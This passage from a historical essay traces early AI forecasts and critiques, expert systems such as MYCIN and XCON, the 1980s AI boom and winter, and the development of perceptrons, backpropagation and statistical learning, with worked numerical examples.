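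Other forecasts of the time were more guarded than Simon's and Minsky's. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He estimated that this left about 15 years in which people and computers would do such thinking as partners, but allowed that it might be 10 or 500. Most early papers on AI gave no dates. In a 1972 poll of computer scientists in or near the field, only about a quarter expected adult human-level systems within twenty years.

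### The doubts of Shannon and Pierce

Claude Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by 1961 he saw large obstacles. In a panel discussion that year, which Muehlhauser quotes, he accepted that a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate any other machine, including the brain if the brain is a machine. But the imitation generally runs much more slowly than the original and requires an exact description of it. The Dartmouth conjecture had assumed that such a description was possible. Shannon pointed out that it was still far off for the brain, because nobody knew the brain's circuitry in detail or even how its individual components worked.

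Shannon wrote that computers were bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight, and he suspected that this was partly because of their design. The computers of the day performed one small operation after another, and a single wrong connection would usually cause an error. The brain seemed to do many things at once, through connections that looked locally random, and it kept working when many of its parts failed. He thought that machines might need a different design to recognise patterns or translate efficiently, one in which groups of components performed each function together and no single component had a simple job. Modern neural networks fit this description well, although they run on conventional digital hardware.

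In 1963 Shannon predicted "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but he expected little from simulated neurons in that time. The largest simulated networks had a few thousand neurons, while he put the brain's total at ten billion (the true number is about 86 billion). He thought the question of what to do if machines became smarter than people was a long way off and might never arise. Muehlhauser finds these expectations reasonable in hindsight and notes that Shannon's reputation was probably greater than Simon's or Minsky's. People in the early 1960s could therefore have found an eminent researcher who disagreed with Simon and Minsky.

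John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories and later chaired the ALPAC committee on translation, spoke on the same panel. He began by admitting that he was no expert on computers and then described what they could not yet do. McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was "static" because it was based on current machines and on practices that were in some cases already obsolete. Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that a 1950s computer, the IBM 704, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. He also said he would bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a human.

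Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He remarked that people enjoy talking about things that nobody can prove will not happen. McCarthy was right that the limits of present machines do not determine what later ones will do. But Minsky had offered possibilities without dates, and Pierce saw that he could not check them or plan around them.

Some sceptics had poor arguments. Mortimer Taube, a librarian who attacked AI in a 1961 book, relied on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. As Muehlhauser notes, Taube never seems to explain why the theorem would rule out intelligence in a machine but not in a brain.

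### Dreyfus's report for RAND

The most thorough criticism came from Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked as a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. RAND recruited Dreyfus through him to evaluate the AI programme that Newell and Simon led. Dreyfus gave a talk at RAND in August 1964, and his report followed in December 1965. He compared the field to alchemy, whose practitioners had some early success distilling mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

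His first argument was based on the field's record. In games, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition, he found that quick success on simple tasks was followed by unexpected difficulty. Machines for reading print were a good example. In August 1957 one researcher expected that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the best estimates were five years. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard thought that for the foreseeable future such devices would handle only very uniform material, such as typescript.

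Dreyfus explained the pattern with a remark by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on translation. Bar-Hillel had observed that early researchers solved many problems quickly, but these were the simplest, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Feigenbaum and Feldman had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon.

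This mistake later became known as the "first-step fallacy", a term Dreyfus credited to Bar-Hillel. A 1982 article in *Fortune* defined it as the assumption that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. An early success may be such a step, but the fallacy is to assume so before anyone knows what the later steps require.

Dreyfus then tried to identify what the programs lacked. In one of Simon's transcripts, a chess player thinking aloud notices that an opposing rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers far fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so the player could hardly have found the rook by examining every possibility. Dreyfus called the first stage "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", which was all that programs could do. He thought zeroing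 in depended on "fringe consciousness", a background awareness of the whole board that draws attention to one part of it.

The second ability Dreyfus said machines lacked was telling what is essential to a problem from what is not. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described a program that planned its proofs by first ignoring minor differences between expressions. To make this work, they had sorted its twelve logical operators into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones before the program ran. Dreyfus argued that the insight lay in this sorting, which people had done.

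The third ability was tolerance of ambiguity, which Dreyfus illustrated with an example from Bar-Hillel. A child looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, and that giving a computer a universal encyclopedia was a fantasy because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Dreyfus added that even if a machine could store all the facts, it could not search through them whenever a word was ambiguous. He argued that recognising complex patterns, such as a painter's style, required all three abilities at once.

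Such failures did not discourage researchers because they assumed that people must think in discrete steps, like a computer, and that they only had to find the right program. Dreyfus attacked this assumption too. One argument for it was that the brain is physical and a computer can simulate any physical process. Dreyfus accepted this but denied that it showed people think in steps. A computer can calculate step by step how a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, but the solution does not carry out those steps. In the same way, a computer might simulate a brain even if people never search through lists in their heads. He thought such a simulation was impossible in practice, since nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long.

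Finally, he argued that digital computers cannot, even in principle, handle some kinds of information. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but the race may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. This is the weakest part of the report, because people also leave out nearly all such facts, and a machine that sometimes loses to a person may still win more often.

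### How the critique has held up

Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously, according to Brey. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft memo by Minsky's MIT colleague Papert (1968), was the most detailed reply. Papert separated three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that there is some limit to what computers can do in principle, that the field was stagnating, and that the limit was only slightly beyond what programs had already done.

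On the first claim, Papert found words like "infinite" too vague to support any conclusion about machines. He also pointed out that Dreyfus repeatedly treated the failure of one obvious method as proof that no method could work. A program can find an item in a long list, for instance, without checking every entry in turn. Papert added that how thinking feels to a person shows very little about how a machine must work to get the same result.

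Papert complained that Dreyfus, in arguing that the field had stagnated, had no measure of progress and cited mostly early papers. Dreyfus's account of chess programs effectively stopped in 1960, and a computer beat him at chess while one of his papers was in press. Papert was right about chess, but the evidence on machine translation favoured Dreyfus, because the ALPAC committee reached much the same conclusion the following year.

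The third claim was the most important for forecasting. Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the "puny machines" of the first decade had failed, and he accused Dreyfus of never considering the question. This was a little unfair, since Dreyfus had written that only experiment could show how much further faster machines and cleverer heuristics would take the field. But Dreyfus also guessed that the limit was near and called continued optimism close to self-delusion. He had no better grounds for this than the optimists had for their view, because a few years of slow progress are as weak a basis for prediction as a few early successes.

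Later judgements have mostly been more favourable than Papert's. Muehlhauser, who expected to side with the AI researchers, concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that researchers rarely answered the report and often misrepresented it when they did. Armstrong and colleagues call the report astonishingly prescient for an outsider's work, especially on ambiguity and context, and fault Dreyfus mainly for taking his predictions to extremes. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom they quote, thought that researchers might have acted on Dreyfus's suggestions much earlier if he had been less aggressive.

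Muehlhauser also suggests that when Dreyfus wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something, he meant a computer running symbolic programs. Dreyfus's report only partly supports this. He wrote that machine learning could not get around the difficulties of language, because learning a language already required the abilities that machines lacked. He also thought real progress in the hardest areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, modelled on the brain. He sorted intelligent activity into four areas, and his verdicts on them can be compared with what happened.

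| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-for-word dictionaries, memorising nonsense syllables | Computers can do it | Correct |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, routine logic | Computers can do it | Correct |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, go | Computers can do it only to a small extent | Wrong: computers beat the best players of both |
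| Informal activity | Everyday language, distorted patterns | Wholly beyond digital computers | Right about symbolic programs, wrong about programs that learn |

Computers overcame Dreyfus's objections about games in two ways. Deep Blue won at chess mostly by counting out on an enormous scale, which showed that chess did not require zeroing in. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned go by playing against itself, has something like both stages. Wollowski (2024) observes in *Alchemy and AI* that it combines search with pattern recognition, which it uses to evaluate positions. Dreyfus had described this division of labour quite well, but he wrongly thought that only a person could zero in.

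Language most clearly shows that Dreyfus was right about one kind of program and wrong about another. Nobody ever wrote down enough facts about boxes and pens for a symbolic program to handle ordinary conversation. Large language models interpret the sentence about the playpen correctly without such a list, because training on a vast amount of text has adjusted their connections to reflect how people use words in context. They run on digital computers, and every step is discrete arithmetic. In effect, they simulate a process that does not itself follow explicit rules, which Dreyfus had conceded in principle but dismissed in practice. They did not need the brain's equations, because a network can be useful without accurately copying a brain. Dreyfus and his brother later distinguished the school of AI that used logic from a rival school that used statistics and saw itself as "idealized, holistic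 neuroscience".

In lecture slides from May 2024, Wollowski concludes that neural networks now outperform people in three of the four fields where Dreyfus had found stagnation, all but problem-solving. This is too sweeping for translation, where relative performance depends on the text and the translator. The exception for problem-solving quickly became outdated, since later models are much stronger at mathematics and programming. Dreyfus's critique remains relevant mainly for its account of why symbolic programs failed and its warning against treating an early success as a known fraction of the distance to human-level intelligence.

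## Expert systems and the retreat from general intelligence, 1973–1993

Lighthill argued that programs did well when people gave them specialised knowledge. He meant this as a criticism of general-purpose problem-solvers, but over the next decade many researchers adopted the use of such knowledge as a method. Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that the field shifted during the 1970s from general problem-solving to expert programs, partly because general, intelligent systems were "very hard" to build.

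### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base is a collection of if–then rules that programmers obtained from specialists. The inference engine is a program that decides which rules to apply and in what order. The engine contains little or no knowledge of the subject, so in principle a builder can keep it and replace the rules to make an expert system for another field. Most expert systems also need a way to handle uncertain evidence.

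MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for blood infections and meningitis. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe, MYCIN's main author, describes an early version with 200 rules. By 1978 the program had almost 500. Under one rule, if a bacterium was gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there was strong evidence that it belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

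MYCIN worked backwards from its goal, as the Logic Theorist had. It first had to establish whether the patient had an organism that needed treatment. By one rule, an organism needed treatment if it was causing significant disease. By another, an organism was probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule could determine where a sample had come from, so the program prompted the doctor for this information. The answers determined which rules it tried next. A doctor who did not see the purpose of a question could type WHY to get an explanation.

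Every rule and fact had a certainty factor between −1 (certainly false) and +1 (certainly true). Doctors could qualify an answer with a whole number from −10 to 10, which the program divided by ten. The table shows the rule about Enterobacteriaceae applied to one case.

| Step | Certainty factor |
|---|---|
| The doctor is certain that the organism is gram-negative | 1.0 |
| The doctor is fairly sure that it is rod-shaped | 0.8 |
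| The doctor is less sure that it is aerobic | 0.6 |
| All three conditions hold (the lowest of the three values) | 0.6 |
| The organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae (0.6 × 0.8, the strength of the rule) | 0.48 |

If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5, MYCIN raised the conclusion's certainty factor from 0.48 to 0.74, closing half of the remaining gap to 1. It did not add the factors because a sum could exceed 1.

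### MYCIN's test against doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, gives the best evidence for MYCIN, a blinded trial first reported in 1979. A physician who did not know the program's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The team added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer.

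| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Share | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% | 0 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 60% | 1 |
| The patients' own doctors | 46 | 57.5% | 0 |
| Five specialists (average) | 44.4 | 55.5% | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN received the most acceptable ratings, 52, while the best of the five specialists received 50. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but not that MYCIN was better than the specialists. Yu and colleagues claimed only that it compared favourably with them, and they named the small number of cases as the main limitation.

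A score of 65% was better than it looks, because the raters also disagreed with one another. In one case, four would have prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four also wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

A human had already examined each patient and written the summary, so the trial tested only the last part of a doctor's work. MYCIN did that part as well as specialists, which no general-purpose program had come close to doing. It never went into routine clinical use. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible.

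### XCON at Digital Equipment

The first great commercial success was R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) later called XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it to check orders for DEC's VAX computers. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the program took a customer's order, added or substituted whatever was needed for a complete system, and drew diagrams of how some 90 components fitted together. DEC's manufacturing division used it regularly from January 1980. Unlike MYCIN, it worked forwards, from the order to a finished design.

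Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, gives an estimate that R1/XCon was saving DEC $40 million a year by 1986. A Middlesex University lecture page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, puts the saving at $25 million and adds that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%. Both figures are second-hand, and it is unclear whether either allows for the cost of keeping the program up to date. Even a saving of $25 million would explain why other companies wanted expert systems.

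Most of these systems were probably much less valuable than XCON. According to Russell and Norvig, the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use by 1988 and saved an estimated $10 million a year. That is an average of $100,000 per system, which is useful but too little to suggest that one could replace a department.

### Why the systems were hard to build and extend

Builders first had to get the rules from specialists. Heckerman (2016) explains part of why this was difficult in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, which sets out criticisms he began publishing in 1986. An expert system of this kind reasons from symptoms to diseases, so its builders had to ask doctors how strongly a symptom points to a disease. Doctors find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom. That judgment also stays valid for longer, because it does not change when the disease or another possible cause of the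 symptom becomes more common.

The numbers were also easy to misread. By Heckerman's analysis, a factor of 0.8 means that the evidence is five times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Such evidence would raise the probability of a disease from 50% to 83%, but from 1% to only about 5%. A doctor who took 0.8 to mean "80% likely" would greatly overestimate the probability of a rare disease.

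Rules also omitted much of what the specialists knew. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN, argued that MYCIN's rules depended on models of disease and a diagnostic strategy that the program did not contain, and that stating these explicitly would make the program easier to understand and modify. Shortliffe mentions, for instance, that the order of the conditions in a rule mattered a great deal, because a well-chosen first condition kept the program from pursuing irrelevant questions. Someone who later edited the rule could not learn this from its wording.

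The deeper problem was that uncertain rules interact. A logical rule, such as "if two lines are parallel, they never meet," holds whatever else is true. MYCIN's designers wanted their rules to be just as independent, so that anyone could add a new one without specifying how it related to the others. Heckerman uses the example of a burglar alarm to show why this does not work.

Two neighbours telephone Mr Holmes to say that his alarm is ringing. One call supports this with a factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9, which together give 0.95. A further rule leads from the alarm to a burglary with a factor of 0.99, so the factor for a burglary is 0.94. Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. He should now think a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the ringing. But the news makes the alarm more certain, so the rule raises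 the factor for a burglary to 0.99.

Adding a rule that counts earthquakes as evidence against burglary does not fix the system, because it would lower Holmes's suspicion even if nobody had reported the alarm. To get every case right with such rules, the programmer needs a separate rule for each combination of observations. Three yes-or-no observations have eight combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Specialised knowledge was meant to limit the combinatorial explosion, but the number of rules needed to encode that knowledge also grew exponentially.

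Heckerman's remedy was the belief network, a diagram of direct dependencies from which a program can calculate the indirect ones using probability theory. MYCIN did well in its trial despite these faults, perhaps because a somewhat inaccurate certainty often leads to the same choice of drug as an accurate one.

Upkeep became a problem because the systems were in use. XCON began with about 750 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that after seven years it had 6,200, about half of which changed every year. That is about twelve rules every working day, and changing one could affect what others did. The program still performed satisfactorily, but DEC found it increasingly difficult to modify and developed a new programming language for its successor. Wright (1993) also names maintenance as the most serious drawback. DEC's product range kept changing,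 and the program could not handle a new product until someone wrote the rules for it.

An expert system could not detect when a problem went beyond its subject. In 1975 MYCIN used 65 kinds of fact to describe a case, and Shortliffe called it a "dubious assumption" that these covered everything of clinical importance. In a 1984 essay, John McCarthy gave the example of a patient with cholera. MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic that would kill the bacteria, but it had no rule about dehydration, which would have killed the patient long before the treatment ended. A human specialist in infections would not make this mistake, because doctors know many things about keeping people alive that nobody would think to include in rules for choosing antibiotics.

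### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Governments took up expert systems and related methods on a far larger scale. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up a research institute, ICOT, to carry it out. ICOT designed machines with many processors working in parallel to run programs written as statements of logic. The planners hoped these machines would hold conversations, translate between languages, interpret pictures and draw inferences from large stores of knowledge. The ministry spent a little over 50 billion yen on the project, roughly $400 million.

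The announcement alarmed Japan's competitors. American companies formed a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. The agency wanted better chips and parallel computers, and planned to demonstrate them in a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

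In both countries AI was only part of the programme, but the planners had committed to producing, by set dates, abilities that researchers did not yet know how to produce.

### The warning of 1984

Some researchers saw the danger at the height of the boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop et al., 1985) is the transcript of a panel discussion at the 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel, described a worst case for the next five years in which Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation would fail, start-ups would collapse, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund AI. He said "some" called this condition the "AI Winter" and mentioned a joke linking it to nuclear winter.

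The phrase was therefore already in use, although *AI winter* says it first appeared as the topic of this debate. The article also says that Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned the business community at the meeting, but Minsky was not on the panel, though Schank was. Both men expressed doubts in *Fortune* that year. According to the magazine, which Muehlhauser quotes, they argued that expert systems mostly used programming techniques about twenty years old, which cheaper computers had made practical.

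Schank, also of Yale, explained how a collapse might happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book or attended a tutorial. When these groups produced less than their employers expected, company presidents would complain to senior officials in the Department of Defense, and research would lose its funding. He considered the press irrelevant. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University blamed a belief that simple designs could do anything if they were large enough. He said people wanted to run 30,000 rules or 50,000 "frames" (packages of stored knowledge) and expected that to be enough.

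However, the panel did not predict a winter. Drew McDermott thought that even a milder version of his scenario was unlikely. Chandrasekaran expected at most an "AI dusk". John McDermott, the author of R1, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against the field, since most systems would be of some use to them. When someone in the audience asked for successful expert systems other than R1, he named several but could not say how much money they saved or how regularly people used them. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a "shakeout" among makers of machines and of expert systems, but thought that government funding would last and probably grow. When a questioner reminded him that severe cuts in the late 1970s had followed DARPA's speech-understanding programme, he put the chances of a repeat at "nil".

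### The second winter

Ohlander was right about the machines. Researchers wrote many AI programs, including MYCIN, in the language Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run it. By about 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough, and the market for the specialised machines collapsed. This would have happened even if expert systems had worked perfectly.

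New managers at DARPA, who thought little of expert systems, cut the agency's AI spending in the late 1980s. DARPA's experimental vehicle could follow roads slowly but was far from the independent scout that the planners had wanted. The agency's support for AI did have some practical results. In 1991 American forces organised transport for the Gulf War with a planning program that DARPA had funded, and the agency later claimed that this one application had repaid three decades of spending on AI.

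The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s, roughly on schedule. ICOT had built working parallel machines, but ordinary computers had improved so fast that few customers had a reason to buy ICOT's. Its machines also lacked the planned ability to converse and translate.

It is harder to say when the expert systems business declined. *AI winter* dates the start of the industry's collapse to 1987, while Russell and Norvig describe growth from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Both accounts can be right if the makers of specialised machines failed first and companies went on using expert systems they had already built. Many firms also changed what they called the work. At the 1984 panel, an employee of a very large company said that its four-person AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI" and preferred "knowledge systems" to "expert systems". Such relabelling makes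 the winter look worse in the records than it was, because useful programs were no longer counted as AI once they became ordinary software.

### What people expected of the boom

The 1984 panel largely supports Muehlhauser's view that the boom was about profitable narrow systems and hardly about human-level machines. John McDermott told the meeting that nobody he dealt with believed, at a concrete level, that super-intelligent programs were "right around the corner", and that he often had to suggest more ambitious uses than his customers did. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, similarly had the impression that the general public vaguely expected wonders but had modest ideas about any particular use. The historian Daniel Crevier remembered reading at the time that broad AI might be many years away but that systems that captured a specialist's decisions were close.

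There is also evidence on the other side. The Fifth Generation's planners promised machines that could converse, translate and see within ten years, and a machine that did all of these well would have had many of the abilities most professions require. Schank described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems companies because he believed such systems contained everything a person knows. Chandrasekaran recalled AI researchers talking about cloning the human mind as late as about 1979. In 1982 *Fortune* asked whether researchers were on the threshold of genuine machine intelligence, though Muehlhauser dismisses this as a hook for an article that was otherwise about the difficulties of narrow programs.

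The Japanese plans are the most serious of these counterexamples because a government paid for them. But they covered a list of abilities and included no forecast that machines would match people across most jobs. Muehlhauser's reading fits researchers and commercial buyers well, and the publicity around the national programmes less well.

His other evidence is the scarcity of forecasts in the collection he examined. Of the three that date from 1971 to 1992, two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and drew little on expert systems. But the collection covers individual predictions, so it would not include promises made by a government project. Muehlhauser also warns that it may be a biased sample, and he knew of no poll of experts on the question between 1972 and 2005. Few experts published dates,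 but that does not show they thought human-level machines were remote.

Schank recalled that around 1974 his colleague Eugene Charniak told him he was promising too much, and he replied that he could do what he wanted in ten years. By 1984 he had not done it and thought he might not manage it in fifty years, while businesses were investing more in AI than ever before.

The second winter is evidence mainly against forecasts that a method that works with a few hundred rules will work with many thousands, and that customers will keep paying for it. It also gave researchers a practical reason to avoid grand claims, because they had seen the field lose its funding because of other people's promises.

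## Machines that learn from data, 1957–2014

Expert systems were hard to build and extend mainly because people had to supply the rules. In another line of research, about as old as the Logic Theorist, researchers instead wrote procedures that let a machine adjust its own numbers until it gave the right answers to a set of examples. For most of the period this approach worked poorly on hard problems, and few people in AI expected much of it.

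### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, began developing the perceptron in 1957. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a "retina" of points that turn on or off in response to light. The points send signals through random connections to association units, each of which fires if the sum of its signals reaches a threshold. The association units drive the response units, which give the answer. Learning changes only how strongly each association unit influences the responses. Rosenblatt simulated the design on an IBM 704, but his main interest was psychology. Rosenblatt (1962) insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model".

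In the 1958 design, units gained strength by being active. The version that became standard a few years later changes the machine only when it makes a mistake. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. If the output is y but the correct answer is t, the update rule is:

w ← w + (t − y)x for each weight, and θ ← θ − (t − y)

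The table shows a perceptron with two inputs learning "or", which is true if at least one input is on. The perceptron starts with all its numbers at zero, and the table lists only the examples it gets wrong.

| Inputs | Correct answer | Output | New weights | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

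After these four corrections it answers every case correctly. Mathematicians proved that the rule succeeds after a finite number of corrections whenever some set of weights answers every example correctly.

No such weights exist for exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of the two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the total is zero and the answer must be 0, so θ cannot be negative. With one input on, the answer must be 1, so each weight must be greater than θ. Their sum is then also greater than θ, so the machine answers 1 when both inputs are on, although the correct answer is 0.

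Rosenblatt had already noticed a related weakness. His perceptron could learn to name the colour of an object on the left, but a command such as "name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult for it, because the task required recognising a relation between two objects. He thought recognising such relations would take a system "more advanced in principle".

### What Minsky and Papert proved

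In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) developed a mathematical theory of such limits. Their perceptron adds up weighted evidence from many detectors, each of which may compute anything about the part of a picture it covers. They had to restrict what a detector could cover, because one that covered the whole picture could compute the answer alone.

One of their theorems shows that a perceptron cannot tell whether all the parts of a figure are connected if each of its detectors covers only a small region. The proof uses a long figure in two pieces. Changing its left end joins the pieces, and so does changing its right end, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. No detector can respond to both ends, so the effects of the two changes add up. Each change alone must raise the total enough to pass the threshold. Both together raise it even further, so the perceptron wrongly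 classifies the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or problem again, and adding more detectors of the same kind does not help.

Minsky and Papert also proved a theorem about parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd or even. According to the lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its detectors takes input from every point. With two points, parity is the same as exclusive-or.

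These theorems do not apply to networks with further layers of adjustable units between the input and the output. Two such "hidden" units are enough for exclusive-or. One comes on if at least one input is on, the other comes on only if both are, and the output is on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert suspected that research on adding layers would be sterile, but they did not prove it. Nobody then had an efficient way to train hidden units.

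Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) attributes the acceptance of this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, whose proponents needed to justify their claim on the field's resources. Olazaran also points out that people rewrote the history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert later mocked the story in *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), casting himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White on behalf of a sister who wants DARPA's money for herself.

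Whatever the book's share of the blame, the approach was "in disrepute" by 1972, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM. Geoffrey Hinton, later its best-known advocate, began graduate work at Edinburgh that year.

### Backpropagation

The perceptron rule compares a unit's output with the correct answer. Examples come with correct answers for the output units but not for the hidden ones, so if a network mistakes a cat for a dog, the rule cannot show which hidden connections to change. Backpropagation solves this by using calculus to work out, for each connection, how much the final error would change if that connection were slightly stronger. This works only if the units respond gradually, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 usually does not react to a small change.

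The smallest possible example has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 2, the correct output is 1, and the two weights start at 0.5 and 0.4. Each unit passes on any positive total it receives.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, hidden unit | 0.5 × 2 | 1.0 |
| Forward pass, output | 0.4 × 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Loss (half the squared error) | ½ × (0.4 − 1)² | 0.18 |
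| Gradient for the output weight | (0.4 − 1) × 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Gradient for the hidden weight | (0.4 − 1) × 0.4 × 2 | −0.48 |
| New output weight | 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.46 |
| New hidden weight | 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.48 | 0.548 |

A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight increases. The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for the hidden weight by multiplying the effects along the path from that weight to the loss. Both gradients are negative here, so increasing either weight reduces the loss, and the update increases each weight by a tenth of the size of its gradient. With the new weights, the same input produces an output of 0.504 instead of 0.4, and the loss falls from 0.18 to 0.12. Training repeats this process over many examples.

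Backpropagation takes little computation because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the weights. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate forward pass for each, so a network with 60 million weights would need 60 million passes for a single example.

David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation in 1986. Others had found the method earlier, but the 1986 paper made it popular by showing that people could train deeper networks, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The paper appeared amid wider interest in representing knowledge across many units as an alternative to symbols, according to a commentary in Communications of the ACM.

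Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton, later trained networks at Bell Labs to read handwriting. According to a history that Understanding AI quotes, his system at one point read more than 10% of cheques deposited in the United States.

The method did much less well on larger and more complex images. Networks with many layers should have given the best results, but they were very difficult to train. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, whose network revived the field in 2012, discussed this in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They wrote that many researchers had wrongly concluded that learning a deep network from random starting weights was too hard, when the networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power. Their account favours their own approach, but their results support it.

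### The statistical turn

Other ways of learning from data replaced neural networks. In speech, translation and vision, researchers increasingly designed a model with adjustable quantities, called parameters, and estimated their values from examples.

The main tool in speech recognition was the hidden Markov model. It treats speech as a series of hidden states, such as parts of sounds, each of which produces a short slice of audio. Its parameters are the probabilities that one state follows another and that a state produces a given slice. The program uses them to find the series of states that best explains a recording. For example, the audio might fit "peach" slightly better than "beach", with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15. But if the previous words were "we swam at the", "beach" might have a probability of 0.02 and "peach" only 0.001. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives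 0.003 for "beach" and 0.0002 for "peach", so the program chooses "beach".

The model also limits the combinatorial explosion. With 40 states and 100 slices of audio, there are 40¹⁰⁰ possible series of states. But because the model assumes that each state depends only on the one before, the program can keep just the best route to each state at each step, which takes about 160,000 comparisons (40 × 40 × 100). Real speech doesn't fit this assumption, but Bostrom found the resulting programs good enough to use for dictating parts of his 2014 book.

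Bayesian networks, the belief networks that Heckerman proposed to remedy MYCIN's faults, did something similar for uncertain facts. In the earlier burglar alarm example, suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each have a 1% chance of happening and that either one always sets off the alarm. If the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary is about 50%. If Mr Holmes then learns of an earthquake, that probability falls back to 1%, as it should. For twenty yes-or-no facts that each depend directly on at most three others, a Bayesian network needs no more than 160 probabilities, instead of one for each of the roughly a million combinations.

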